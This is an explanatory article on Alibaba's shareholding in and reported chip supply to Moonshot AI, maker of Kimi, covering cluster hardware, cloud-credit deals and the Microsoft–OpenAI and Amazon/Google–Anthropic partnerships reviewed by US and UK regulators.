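# Alibaba as investor in and compute supplier to Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi K3

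## Moonshot, Alibaba and the chips in question

Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, owns part of Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that develops the Kimi family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Alibaba also reportedly rents Moonshot about 20,000 chips from the American designer Nvidia, and it has a competing model family, Qwen. The ownership is undisputed, but the chip agreement is less certain because it rests on a Bloomberg News story of 31 July 2026 that cited unnamed people. According to Anhata Rooprai's summary of that story for Reuters, Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud, and its Nvidia chips provide a key portion of the computing power behind Kimi. Reuters could not confirm this independently. An Alibaba spokesperson called the alleged supply of one chip, the H200, "completely groundless". According to the technology news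 site The Next Web, Alibaba did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement itself and declined to say which chips it involves, a detail that heavily affects the agreement's value to Moonshot.

### The two companies

Yang Zhilin, who had done research at Google and Meta and taught at Tsinghua University, started Moonshot in early 2023, according to the investor research site Sacra. He had earlier earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh (Fortune, 2026). The first Kimi chatbot appeared in October 2023, and its selling point was that it could take in up to 200,000 Chinese characters at once. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) lists the internet companies Tencent and Meituan and the investment firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China, among Moonshot's backers, alongside Alibaba.

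Moonshot publishes its main models as open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and run them. This has won it users well outside China. In March 2026 the American company Cursor acknowledged that its coding agent ran on top of Kimi K2.5. In July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model to date. Moonshot said K3 performed close to Fable 5, then perhaps the most powerful model that the American developer Anthropic sold to the public. According to Gordon, K3 costs $15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output and Fable 5 costs $50.

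Moonshot gives its models away but also sells access to Kimi, so it still needs chips once training is over. Every answer takes compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because compute was short, according to a headline in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Earlier in the year, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026).

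Alibaba is a far larger and older business, and most of it has nothing to do with Moonshot. Its Cloud Intelligence Group rents out the chips. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) cites rankings from two market researchers: IDC ranks the company as China's largest provider of public cloud services by 2025 revenue, and Gartner ranks it fourth in the world in rented computing infrastructure. The group's revenue from outside customers grew 40% in the quarter to March 2026, and AI-related products made up 30% of that revenue. This growth depends on customers such as AI developers that rent thousands of chips.

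Alibaba also builds Qwen, which it sells to businesses through its cloud and offers to consumers in an app it launched in November 2025. Moonshot is therefore both an Alibaba investment and a competitor. According to Rooprai's summary of the Bloomberg story, Kimi had passed Qwen on key performance measures with access to similar resources, which disappointed some Alibaba employees.

Alibaba also designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head. According to the annual report, T-Head's processor is in production at scale for both training and running models. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that about 560,000 of T-Head's Zhenwu chips had shipped and that Alibaba claims the newest version has three times the performance of Nvidia's H20. The chips in the reported Moonshot agreement, however, are Nvidia's.

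### What a cluster is for

Training a model means running text through it, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and slightly adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. A model of Kimi's size does not fit into the memory of one chip, and one chip would take far too long to do the calculations. Developers therefore use a cluster, which is many AI chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on a single training run.

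Glenn K. Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5* reproduces a passage in which Moonshot's engineers describe how they did this for Kimi K2.5. They cut the model's layers into 16 successive stages. They also spread its "experts" over 16 chips (experts are sub-networks, and the model uses only a few of them for any one token). This took 256 chips (16 × 16), or 32 servers of eight. Moonshot could enlarge a run by adding blocks of 32 servers, each working on different text.

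After every training step, these blocks have to combine their corrections so that they all start the next step from the same parameters, and a slow connection anywhere delays the rest. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips at DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. One step took about 20 seconds, including about two seconds when the chips sat idle, waiting for work from another stage. Chips in the same server could exchange data about four times as fast as chips in different servers, so DeepSeek's engineers redesigned the model to limit each token to experts on at most four servers.

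The network that Zhao and colleagues describe could in theory join 16,384 chips with two layers of switches, although DeepSeek installed just over two thousand chips because of "policy and regulatory constraints". A single network of twenty thousand chips would need a third layer of the same switches. In the paper's cost comparison, a standard three-layer network costs about $7,500 per connection, against $4,400 for the two-layer one. A company like Alibaba could afford that, but someone would have to build the network deliberately. Neither Rooprai nor The Next Web gives the layout of the Alibaba chips, and The Next Web calls even their physical location unclear. If they are in several distant buildings, Moonshot could still use all of them, but it could not easily use them all for one training run.

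Serving users puts far fewer constraints on hardware than training does. Each person's conversation is independent of the others, so a company can copy the finished model onto many small groups of chips and send each request to whichever group is free. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's rival hardware, describes DeepSeek's setup, in which units of 32 chips process users' prompts and units of 144 chips generate the answers. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters, on 128 H200s. K3 is nearly three times as large and needs more memory, but the same principle applies. The groups can be in different cities or countries, and different groups can use different makes of chip.

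The Next Web reports without qualification that Moonshot trained K3 on the Alibaba chips. Rooprai describes the chips more loosely as a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models, which would also cover chips used mostly to answer users' questions.

### Renting, owning and cloud credits

A developer can buy its chips or rent them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives representative prices of $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100 and $30,000 to $35,000 for an H200. At those prices, 20,000 chips would cost between $500 million and $700 million, excluding networking, buildings and electricity. Prices in China may well differ. Moonshot's entire December 2025 funding round raised $500 million, according to Sacra.

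Renting turns that outlay into a running cost. The customer pays for each hour it uses a chip, or reserves a block of chips for months or years. The cloud company bears the risk that the chips lose value when a faster generation comes out. In exchange, it keeps the chips and decides who gets them when the contract ends. A developer that rents most of its compute from one supplier has little protection against losing access beyond its contract and the difficulty the supplier would have finding another customer.

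American law has also treated buying chips and renting them differently. US export controls require a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China. Under these rules, it was a breach for a Chinese company to buy restricted chips, but renting time on them was generally legal, according to The Next Web. This legal difference narrowed in November 2026. Washington announced a rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

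Alibaba paid for part of its Moonshot stake in cloud credits, which are prepaid rights to use a cloud company's services. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 million of a start-up's shares with $60 million in cash and $40 million in credits. The start-up has sold $100 million of shares, but it can spend $40 million of the proceeds only on the investor's cloud. The credits cost the investor less than $40 million, because it can provide the services for less than their list price. They also bring in a customer that will build its software around that cloud and may stay after the credits run out. The start-up may be content with the arrangement, because it would have spent much of the money on compute anyway and credits can secure chips that are hard to find. Whether it got a good deal depends on the price at which it can redeem the credits, which outsiders seldom learn.

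### Hopper and Blackwell

Nvidia's Hopper generation of AI chips began with the H100 in 2022. It also includes the H200, which has more memory, and two versions for the Chinese market, the H800 and the H20. Blackwell is the next generation, and the B300 is its flagship.

The table gives each chip's "dense" speed in trillions of operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, which apply only when the chip can skip zeros in a regular pattern. For example, it lists 1,979 trillion for the H200, so the dense speed is about 990. The B300 speed is derived the same way from Nvidia's total for an eight-chip server, and the B300 memory figure comes from Supermicro's datasheet *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025). The H20 figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.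 The H800 speed is calculated from DeepSeek's measurements. Zhao and colleagues got 432 trillion operations per second from each chip and put that at 43.7% of the maximum, so the maximum is about 990. The link speeds are for chips in the same server and add both directions together.

| Chip | Generation | Memory | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Links between chips | Sale to China |
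|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Hopper | 80 GB | 990 | 900 GB/s | Barred through 2025 |
| H200 | Hopper | 141 GB | 990 | 900 GB/s | Approved December 2025 |
| H800 | Hopper | 80 GB | 990 | 400 GB/s | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | Hopper | 96 GB | 148 | 900 GB/s | Yes, later by licence |
| B300 | Blackwell | 288 GB | 2,250 | 1,800 GB/s | Barred |

The dates for the H200 and the H800 come from MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could sell to China until the H200 decision.

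A report of "20,000 Hopper chips" could describe very different amounts of computing power, depending on the model. Three of the four Hopper chips do arithmetic at the same speed, and the fourth, the H20, is between six and seven times slower. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) puts the gap at almost six times. Twenty thousand H200s have a combined maximum of about 20 quintillion operations per second, compared with 3 quintillion for the same number of H20s. Matching the H200s would take about 134,000 H20s.

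The gap is much smaller for serving. When a model writes an answer, the chip spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory, and Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast. It moves 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100 and 4.8 for the H200. The dispute over chip type is therefore mostly about training, since twenty thousand H20s would serve Kimi's users well but would be rather poor for training its successor.

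A large cluster of the faster Hopper chips was still powerful in 2026. The speed gap between Hopper's H200 and Blackwell's B300 is smaller than the gap among Hopper chips. A B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200 at 16-bit arithmetic, so 20,000 H200s equal nearly 9,000 B300s on paper. The Institute for Progress estimates that an H200 delivers about 70% as much training speed per dollar as a B300 when using 8-bit numbers. It also found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips.

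If Alibaba has Hopper chips, the H800 is an obvious candidate. Nvidia could sell it to Chinese companies until October 2023, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on H800 clusters. It calculates as fast as an H200 but has less memory and slower links between chips, and DeepSeek has shown that good engineers can work around the slower links. Twenty thousand H800s would be consistent with both Bloomberg's "Hopper" and Alibaba's denial about H200s, but not with the several sources who, according to The Next Web, named the H200 specifically. No public evidence settles the question. Moonshot's technical report on K3 mentions tests on H200s and on other makers' chips, as Lü Qian (吕倩, 2026) reported for Yicai, and Moonshot gives speeds on the H20 for FlashKDA, separate software it released alongside the model. But such tests need only a few chips, which Moonshot could have rented from almost anyone.

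## How Microsoft and Amazon came to invest in AI developers that rent their computers, 2019 to January 2025

Alibaba has a stake in Moonshot and a contract to rent it chips. American companies were the first to form such investor-cloud partnerships, in which a cloud company owns part of an AI developer and also rents it compute. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2019 and became its only cloud supplier. Google and Amazon later made similar but looser deals with Anthropic. Far more is public about the American deals than about Alibaba's, because competition authorities in Washington and London obtained contracts and internal documents and published parts of them.

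### How the money moves

The cloud company pays the developer in cash, or partly in cloud credits, and receives shares or convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares later, which lets the two sides put off agreeing on what the developer is worth. The developer also commits to spending a set amount on the investor's cloud over several years. It trains and runs its models there, paying partly with the investor's money, and the cloud company reports those payments as revenue. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, calls this "circular spending".

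In this invented example, a cloud company pays $1 billion in cash for 10% of a developer, and the developer agrees to spend $800 million on the company's cloud, spread evenly over four years. Each dollar of cloud service costs the company 60 cents to provide, including electricity, staff and the falling value of the chips. The table ignores tax and any change in the value of the shares.

| | Cloud company | Developer |
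|---|---|---|
| At signing | Cash falls by $1,000m; shares worth $1,000m join its assets | Cash rises by $1,000m, with no debt to repay |
| Each year | Revenue of $200m, costs of $120m, profit of $80m | Cloud expense of $200m |
| After four years | Total revenue of $800m and profit of $320m; it still holds the shares | $800m has gone on cloud services, leaving $200m for everything else |
| If the developer then fails | Writes off $1,000m, for a net loss of $680m | Founders, staff and other investors lose the value of their shares |

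The initial payment does not reduce the cloud company's profit, because the company exchanges cash for shares of equal value. The services it then sells increase its profit every year. Readers of its accounts usually cannot distinguish this $200 million a year from revenue from customers who spent their own money.

If the developer fails after four years, an ordinary investor who paid $1 billion for the same shares loses all of it, while the cloud company loses $680 million because it has made $320 million on the services. The $320 million reduces the loss only if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. If other customers would have rented them at the same price, the cloud company would have made that money anyway, and the failure costs it the full $1 billion.

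A shortage does help the investor in another way, since it can quickly rent the developer's chips to someone else. In an internal document quoted by FTC staff, one of the American cloud companies expected that if its partner defaulted, it would recover its spending on equipment by reselling the capacity or using it internally.

Paying in credits reduces a cloud company's loss if the developer fails early. If the company pays $200 million in cash and $800 million in credits, its outlay over four years is the same $680 million, made up of the cash and the $480 million it spends to provide the services. But suppose the developer collapses after two years, having spent $400 million on the cloud and the rest of its money elsewhere. An investor that paid in cash has lost $840 million, while one that used credits has lost $440 million, because half of the credits were never used. This gives a cloud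 company a good reason to prefer credits, which Alibaba used for part of its Moonshot stake.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. In March 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. OpenAI (2019) explained that its research needed a lot of capital for computing power. It chose to raise this by licensing some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. Building a product was the obvious way to raise the money, but it would have changed what the organisation worked on.

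OpenAI also named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft (2019) announced that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and that the two companies would build supercomputers together. The deal gave Microsoft a prominent cloud customer, as Bass (2019) pointed out in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*. In 2020 Microsoft unveiled a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI's exclusive use, and ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed.

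Microsoft invested an undisclosed sum in OpenAI in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Microsoft (2023) announced only a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment". Most of what is known about the contracts comes from *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK. The published version leaves out many commercially sensitive details.

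The main 2023 agreement runs until 2030. It required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI to buy their capacity and host all its models and services on Azure. In return for its money, Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with some exceptions, most notably artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for a future system with expert-level mastery of many fields. Both companies could sell products based on the technology, and they shared some of the resulting revenue.

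Microsoft, like OpenAI's other investors, could earn only up to a certain multiple of what it had put in, and any profit above that would go to the non-profit. FTC staff cite reports that Microsoft's limit was $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it had invested by 2023. The limit would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

Microsoft had little formal say in how OpenAI was run. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed that right. Its vetoes covered only matters on which investors normally want protection. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 17 November 2023, Microsoft learned of it less than an hour before the public did.

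The next few days showed how much influence Microsoft had without a board seat. It hired Altman to run a new research lab and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. A large majority of the staff threatened to do so, and on 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said around then that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work. Unlike most investors, Microsoft could make that threat because it held both a licence to the models and the machines they ran on. Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat on the board in December and gave it up in July 2024.

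In October 2024 Microsoft reportedly invested another $750 million in OpenAI. OpenAI needed more compute, and in January 2025 the companies loosened their exclusive arrangement. Microsoft now had a right of first refusal on new capacity, and OpenAI could buy whatever Microsoft declined to provide from another supplier. Azure remained the only permitted host for OpenAI's API, the paid connection through which other companies' software uses its models. Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. The new terms allowed for Stargate, OpenAI's venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, which proposed to spend an initial $100 billion on American data centres. The companies have since changed their terms again.

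### Anthropic's two investors

Anthropic took money from two cloud companies, Google and Amazon, and gave neither exclusivity. Google invested first, paying $300 million in early 2023 for a reported 10% stake and becoming Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider" (Meyer, 2023, *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF*). Press reports put Google's total commitment at $2.55 billion by the end of that year.

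In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it paid $1.25 billion that month and $2.75 billion in March 2024. In return it received notes convertible into non-voting shares. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, became Anthropic's "primary" cloud provider, which left Anthropic free to keep renting from Google. Amazon announced a second $4 billion investment in November 2024 and became Anthropic's "primary training partner".

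Amazon wanted Anthropic to use Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, which compete with Nvidia's. An AI chip is hard to sell without a demanding customer to show that it works. Anthropic agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's chips and to help develop later versions of them. It wrote in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* that it would use them "in addition to existing solutions". Google likewise supplied its own AI chips, called TPUs, alongside Nvidia's. One of the cloud companies wrote in internal documents that its partnership would keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

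Google and Amazon both had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business matters. Google had no board seat, and the published part of the Amazon decision mentions none for Amazon. Press reports suggested that both companies also received a share of some of Anthropic's revenue, but the percentages are not public.

Anthropic reportedly promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years and at least $3 billion on Google's. The total, at least $7 billion, was more than the $6.55 billion the two companies were investing alongside these commitments ($4 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google). Anthropic had years to spend the money and could also draw on its revenue and other investors' funds, but the figures show how much of the value of these deals lay in the cloud contracts. They exclude Amazon's second $4 billion investment and any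 commitment Anthropic made in return for it.

### What the FTC's staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal documents, using its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published their report a year later. They did not assess whether the deals were legal, and because they had to protect trade secrets, readers often cannot tell which company wrote which document.

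At least one cloud company said publicly that its investment was separate from the developer's spending commitment and that different teams had handled the two. But internal documents suggest that more than one of the companies saw them as linked. One company's list of strategic reasons for a partnership began with the chance of a large cloud commitment. Some developers also received much larger discounts than certain ones the cloud companies advertised, although the staff could not compare these with other big customers' private discounts. A steep discount would reduce the profit that protects the investor in the example above.

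The staff's first concern was whether companies outside the partnerships could get compute. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which encouraged hoarding. This is good evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence that the partnerships caused it, since a large customer that the cloud company had not invested in could have taken the same chips. When the staff published, they did not know whether the start-ups' access had improved.

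The staff also worried about lock-in, meaning that a developer might find it too expensive to leave. Spending commitments and technical work are both obstacles. Software written for one company's chips often needs rewriting for another's, and customers can rent Trainium only from Amazon, so a developer that relied on it would have to change both its chips and its cloud to leave. The staff's other example is weaker because it concerns GPT-2, an old model by then. They found a note reading "move to azure" in OpenAI's public code from December 2020, 17 months after the Microsoft deal, and inferred that OpenAI was still moving. Moonshot would probably face less of this technical difficulty if it rents Nvidia chips from Alibaba, because other clouds offer them too.

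The most specific evidence in the FTC staff report concerns sensitive information. It bears directly on Alibaba, which has its own models to sell, as all three American cloud companies did. One received weekly figures on its partner's revenue. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. One of the five companies identified in a document the risk that a cloud company would end up "cloning" its partner's research. FTC staff also found at least one contract that barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before it appeared on the investor's cloud.

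Any cloud provider learns something about its customers, such as how many chips they use and when. Microsoft and Amazon learned a good deal more by investing in the AI developers they supplied. One of them called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. Knowing those needs helps a company decide where to build data centres and what chips to design.

The FTC published the report in the last days of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, two commissioners in the incoming majority, dissented from part of it (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). In *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore (2025) still expected the report's findings on the cloud companies' power to remain relevant under the new administration.

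### Three decisions in Britain

The CMA can review a deal only if one company gains some degree of control over another, and the law recognises three levels. The lowest is "material influence" over the other company's commercial policy. The next is "de facto control", the ability to decide that policy in practice, and the highest is a controlling interest. The deal must also meet a size test. When the CMA reviewed the Anthropic deals, either the target had to have UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.

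In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon's deal with Anthropic did not meet the size test for a merger review. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA found no market in which the two companies had a combined share of at least 25%. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

Two months later, in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. It gave weight to the fact that Google had no votes or board seat. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might well differ from Google's. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged not to depend on a single company for compute, funding or sales. The CMA read a large number of internal documents and found that most contact between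 the two companies was about technical matters.

The authority took much longer over Microsoft's case, opening its investigation in December 2023, after Altman's return, and publishing its conclusion in March 2025. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. By then the legal deadline for reviewing its acquisition of that influence had passed, so the authority could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

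OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. It first said that Microsoft had neither influence nor control. In September 2024 it made a further submission, which discussed Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its power. The published decision leaves most of the five inputs blank. The companies were changing their compute agreement at about this time, so OpenAI may have had reasons to stress its dependence on Microsoft.

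The CMA had internal documents from both companies, however, and concluded that control of OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure". Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI reached an agreement with Apple, raised money from other investors and found other sources of compute. The CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

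The loosening of exclusivity in January 2025, six weeks before the decision, contributed to this result. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure on regulators to favour economic growth also played a part. The authority said that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

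### Funding and dependence

The best argument for these deals is that AI developers needed more money than they could earn. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and predicted $5 billion to $10 billion for 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion. A cloud company has the necessary cash and chips, and it can take a larger risk than a bank because it also expects to profit from the cloud contract. After the British decision on its own deal, Amazon said that by investing in Anthropic it was "helping to spur entry and competition", according to Computing's *CMA clears Amazon’s £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic*. The claim is self-interested but fairly plausible, since Anthropic did become a serious competitor to OpenAI.

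Critics reply that the same money can remove competitors. Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that "double-spend[ing]" on AI models made no sense when they had already invested in a developer. If the company acted on this, one fewer independent attempt was made to build such models. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, urged the British authority to act early. It argued that partnerships had helped Google defend a monopoly in search that would now be difficult and expensive to undo.

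Neither authority had the evidence to say what would have happened without the deals. In 2019 OpenAI had no product and few other ways to pay for a supercomputer, so Microsoft's money probably made a large difference. By October 2024 OpenAI could raise $6.6 billion in a single round, mostly from investors other than Microsoft, so the argument that it needed Microsoft's money was much weaker.

The argument for exclusivity was weak even earlier. Amazon and Google committed billions of dollars to Anthropic without it, and Anthropic could use each supplier to protect itself against the other. OpenAI had only one supplier until 2025, and the British authority found that an investor had used compute to put pressure on OpenAI. So the size of Alibaba's shareholding in Moonshot probably matters less than whether Moonshot could find a similar number of chips elsewhere.

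## Alibaba's stake in Moonshot and the part paid in cloud credits, 2024 to mid-2026

The strongest evidence about the shareholding is an entry in Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024). In the year to 31 March 2024, Alibaba invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot for about 36% of its equity, in preferred stock. The entry gives no other terms.

Alibaba's investment made up most of a $1 billion funding round in February 2024, at the time the largest single financing for a Chinese AI start-up. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people in a story carried by Gulf News, reported that Alibaba led the round with Monolith Management, an investment firm that already owned part of Moonshot. The round raised Moonshot's valuation to about $2.5 billion, from $300 million at its first funding round.

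These figures are slightly inconsistent. Paying $0.8 billion for 36% implies a valuation of about $2.2 billion, as The Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Becomes Major Shareholder in 'China's OpenAI' Moonshot* pointed out. At a valuation of $2.5 billion, the same money would have bought only 32%. Rounding explains only part of the gap. Alibaba wrote that it had invested "a total of" $0.8 billion, so it may have bought its shares in more than one step and paid less for some of them.

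The $2.5 billion valuation is almost certainly "post-money", meaning it includes the sum being raised. If it were "pre-money", which excludes that sum, Moonshot would have been worth $3.5 billion after the round and Alibaba would have received only 23%. Press reports often omit which kind of valuation they mean, which causes much of the apparent conflict over Moonshot's later rounds.

### What preferred stock usually gives a holder

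Start-ups normally sell preferred stock to investors and keep ordinary shares for founders and staff. The main difference is that if the company is sold or closes, preferred holders can usually take back what they paid before ordinary shareholders receive anything. They can instead convert their shares into ordinary ones and take their percentage of the proceeds, if that is worth more.

If Alibaba had these standard terms and another company had bought Moonshot for $1 billion soon after the 2024 round, Alibaba could have claimed its $800 million instead of taking $360 million for its 36% stake. Converting would have paid better only at a price above about $2.2 billion. This calculation ignores the claims of Moonshot's other preferred holders. If the contract counted the cloud credits at face value, Alibaba could have demanded cash for hundreds of millions of dollars that it had supplied as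 computing services.

Preferred shareholders often have a say in the business too. They may be able to appoint a director, see the accounts, buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage, and veto a sale of the company or the issue of shares that rank above theirs. Chinese investors often negotiate the right to make the company buy back their shares if it fails to list by a certain date. In Hong Kong, where Moonshot reportedly plans to list, these rights normally end when the shares start trading.

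Only the approximate sum, the approximate percentage and the type of stock are public, so outsiders don't know which of these rights Alibaba has. Alibaba could influence Moonshot's choice of cloud supplier quite directly if its 36% stake came with a board seat and several vetoes, but with only financial protection it would have to rely on persuasion or its position as a supplier.

The type of stock also affects Alibaba's accounts. Under American accounting rules, which Alibaba follows, a company that owns 20% or more of another's ordinary shares usually has to report its share of the other's profits and losses. Preferred stock with a real claim to be repaid first is generally exempt. Alibaba could therefore probably own over a third of a loss-making start-up without reporting its share of the losses.

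### Just under half in credits

Two people familiar with the deal told the *Financial Times* that just under half of the $800 million was in cloud credits. The newspaper reported this in May 2024, and Futu republished the article as *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*. Alibaba declined to comment. The annual report entry does not mention the credits.

The newspaper described this as an attempt to repeat Microsoft's success with OpenAI. But one person said Microsoft and Amazon had given developers cash, whereas Alibaba's money never reached the start-up. It stayed in an escrow account, which neither side can draw on freely, and Alibaba could count it as revenue (presumably as the start-up used the services, which is when accounting rules normally allow it). Because Moonshot never held the money, it could not delay its cloud spending, or break its promise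 and argue about it later, as a developer with cash could.

The credits may have been worth less to Moonshot than their face value. Assume that "just under half" means $390 million and that a customer of Moonshot's size could have negotiated 30% off Alibaba's list prices. If Moonshot had to redeem its credits at list price, they were worth $273 million to it. Alibaba would in effect have paid $683 million for its 36%, which values Moonshot at $1.9 billion. The 30% discount is hypothetical, but the example shows that paying in credits can make a start-up look more valuable than it is.

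A shortage of chips raises the value of credits. "Providing compute is actually more valuable than cash," a Chinese AI scientist told the *Financial Times*, because a cluster of 10,000 chips was very hard to find and Alibaba had one. If Moonshot could not have rented such a cluster elsewhere at a reasonable price, a dollar of credit may well have been worth more to it than a dollar of cash. This argument is strongest for 2024, and it assumes that the credits came with priority access to the chips, since credits are much less useful if the customer still has to wait in a queue.

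AI start-ups such as Moonshot relied on the big Chinese internet companies for money because American venture capital had largely left China and the domestic venture industry was in a downturn. This weakened their position when they negotiated cloud prices, according to one person with knowledge of the deals. The social media company Xiaohongshu also offered start-ups a service in exchange for shares, in its case promotion on its platform, according to two people cited in Futu's copy of the article.

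Alibaba had reasons to be generous with compute. Its cloud business had been growing by single digits since 2022, and in November 2023 it cancelled plans to list that business separately. It also owned a large stock of Nvidia chips that would lose value once a newer generation came out. In a shareholder letter in Alibaba's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2024), chairman Joe Tsai and chief executive Eddie Wu wrote that investment in large language models drives cloud growth, because training and using them takes computing resources. They were writing mainly about Alibaba's own models, but the reasoning applies equally to models from the start-ups it funded.

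### Stakes in Moonshot's rivals

Alibaba backed most of the leading Chinese AI start-ups at about the same time. It joined a round of more than $300 million for Zhipu in 2023 alongside Tencent, its long-time rival, and led a round for MiniMax in March 2024. It also invested in 01.AI and in Baichuan, which Tencent had also backed, according to Fortune (2024). Wu personally oversaw the investments in Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

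Alibaba previously bought control of companies, sometimes with heavy losses. It lost more than 25 billion yuan on the supermarket chain Sun Art, according to Chen (2026), in *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba's strategic investments are paying off*. It has since preferred minority stakes along the AI supply chain, including nearly 5% of the memory-chip maker CXMT. By July 2026, Baichuan and 01.AI had moved away from developing their own foundation models, while Zhipu had listed and its share price had risen sharply.

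Investing in several developers makes sense for a cloud company, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell which would succeed, but all of them needed compute. The developers have more reason to be uneasy, because Alibaba sells its own Qwen models and may learn about the plans and computing needs of several competitors as their shareholder and, in some cases, their supplier. American regulators found that cloud companies used such information for their own planning, but there is no comparable evidence about Alibaba.

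Tencent later invested in Moonshot too. Bloomberg did not name it among the company's backers in February 2024, but it took part in the December 2025 round, and by February 2026 the press was calling it an existing investor. Tencent runs its own large cloud business, so it has an interest in keeping Moonshot from depending entirely on Alibaba.

### Moonshot's later funding rounds

For almost two years after Alibaba's investment, Moonshot raised little. The data site DefiLlama lists one round in August 2024, for $300 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion. Kimi then lost ground to DeepSeek. According to Sacra, Kimi's monthly audience fell from more than 20 million to about 9 million by the end of 2025.

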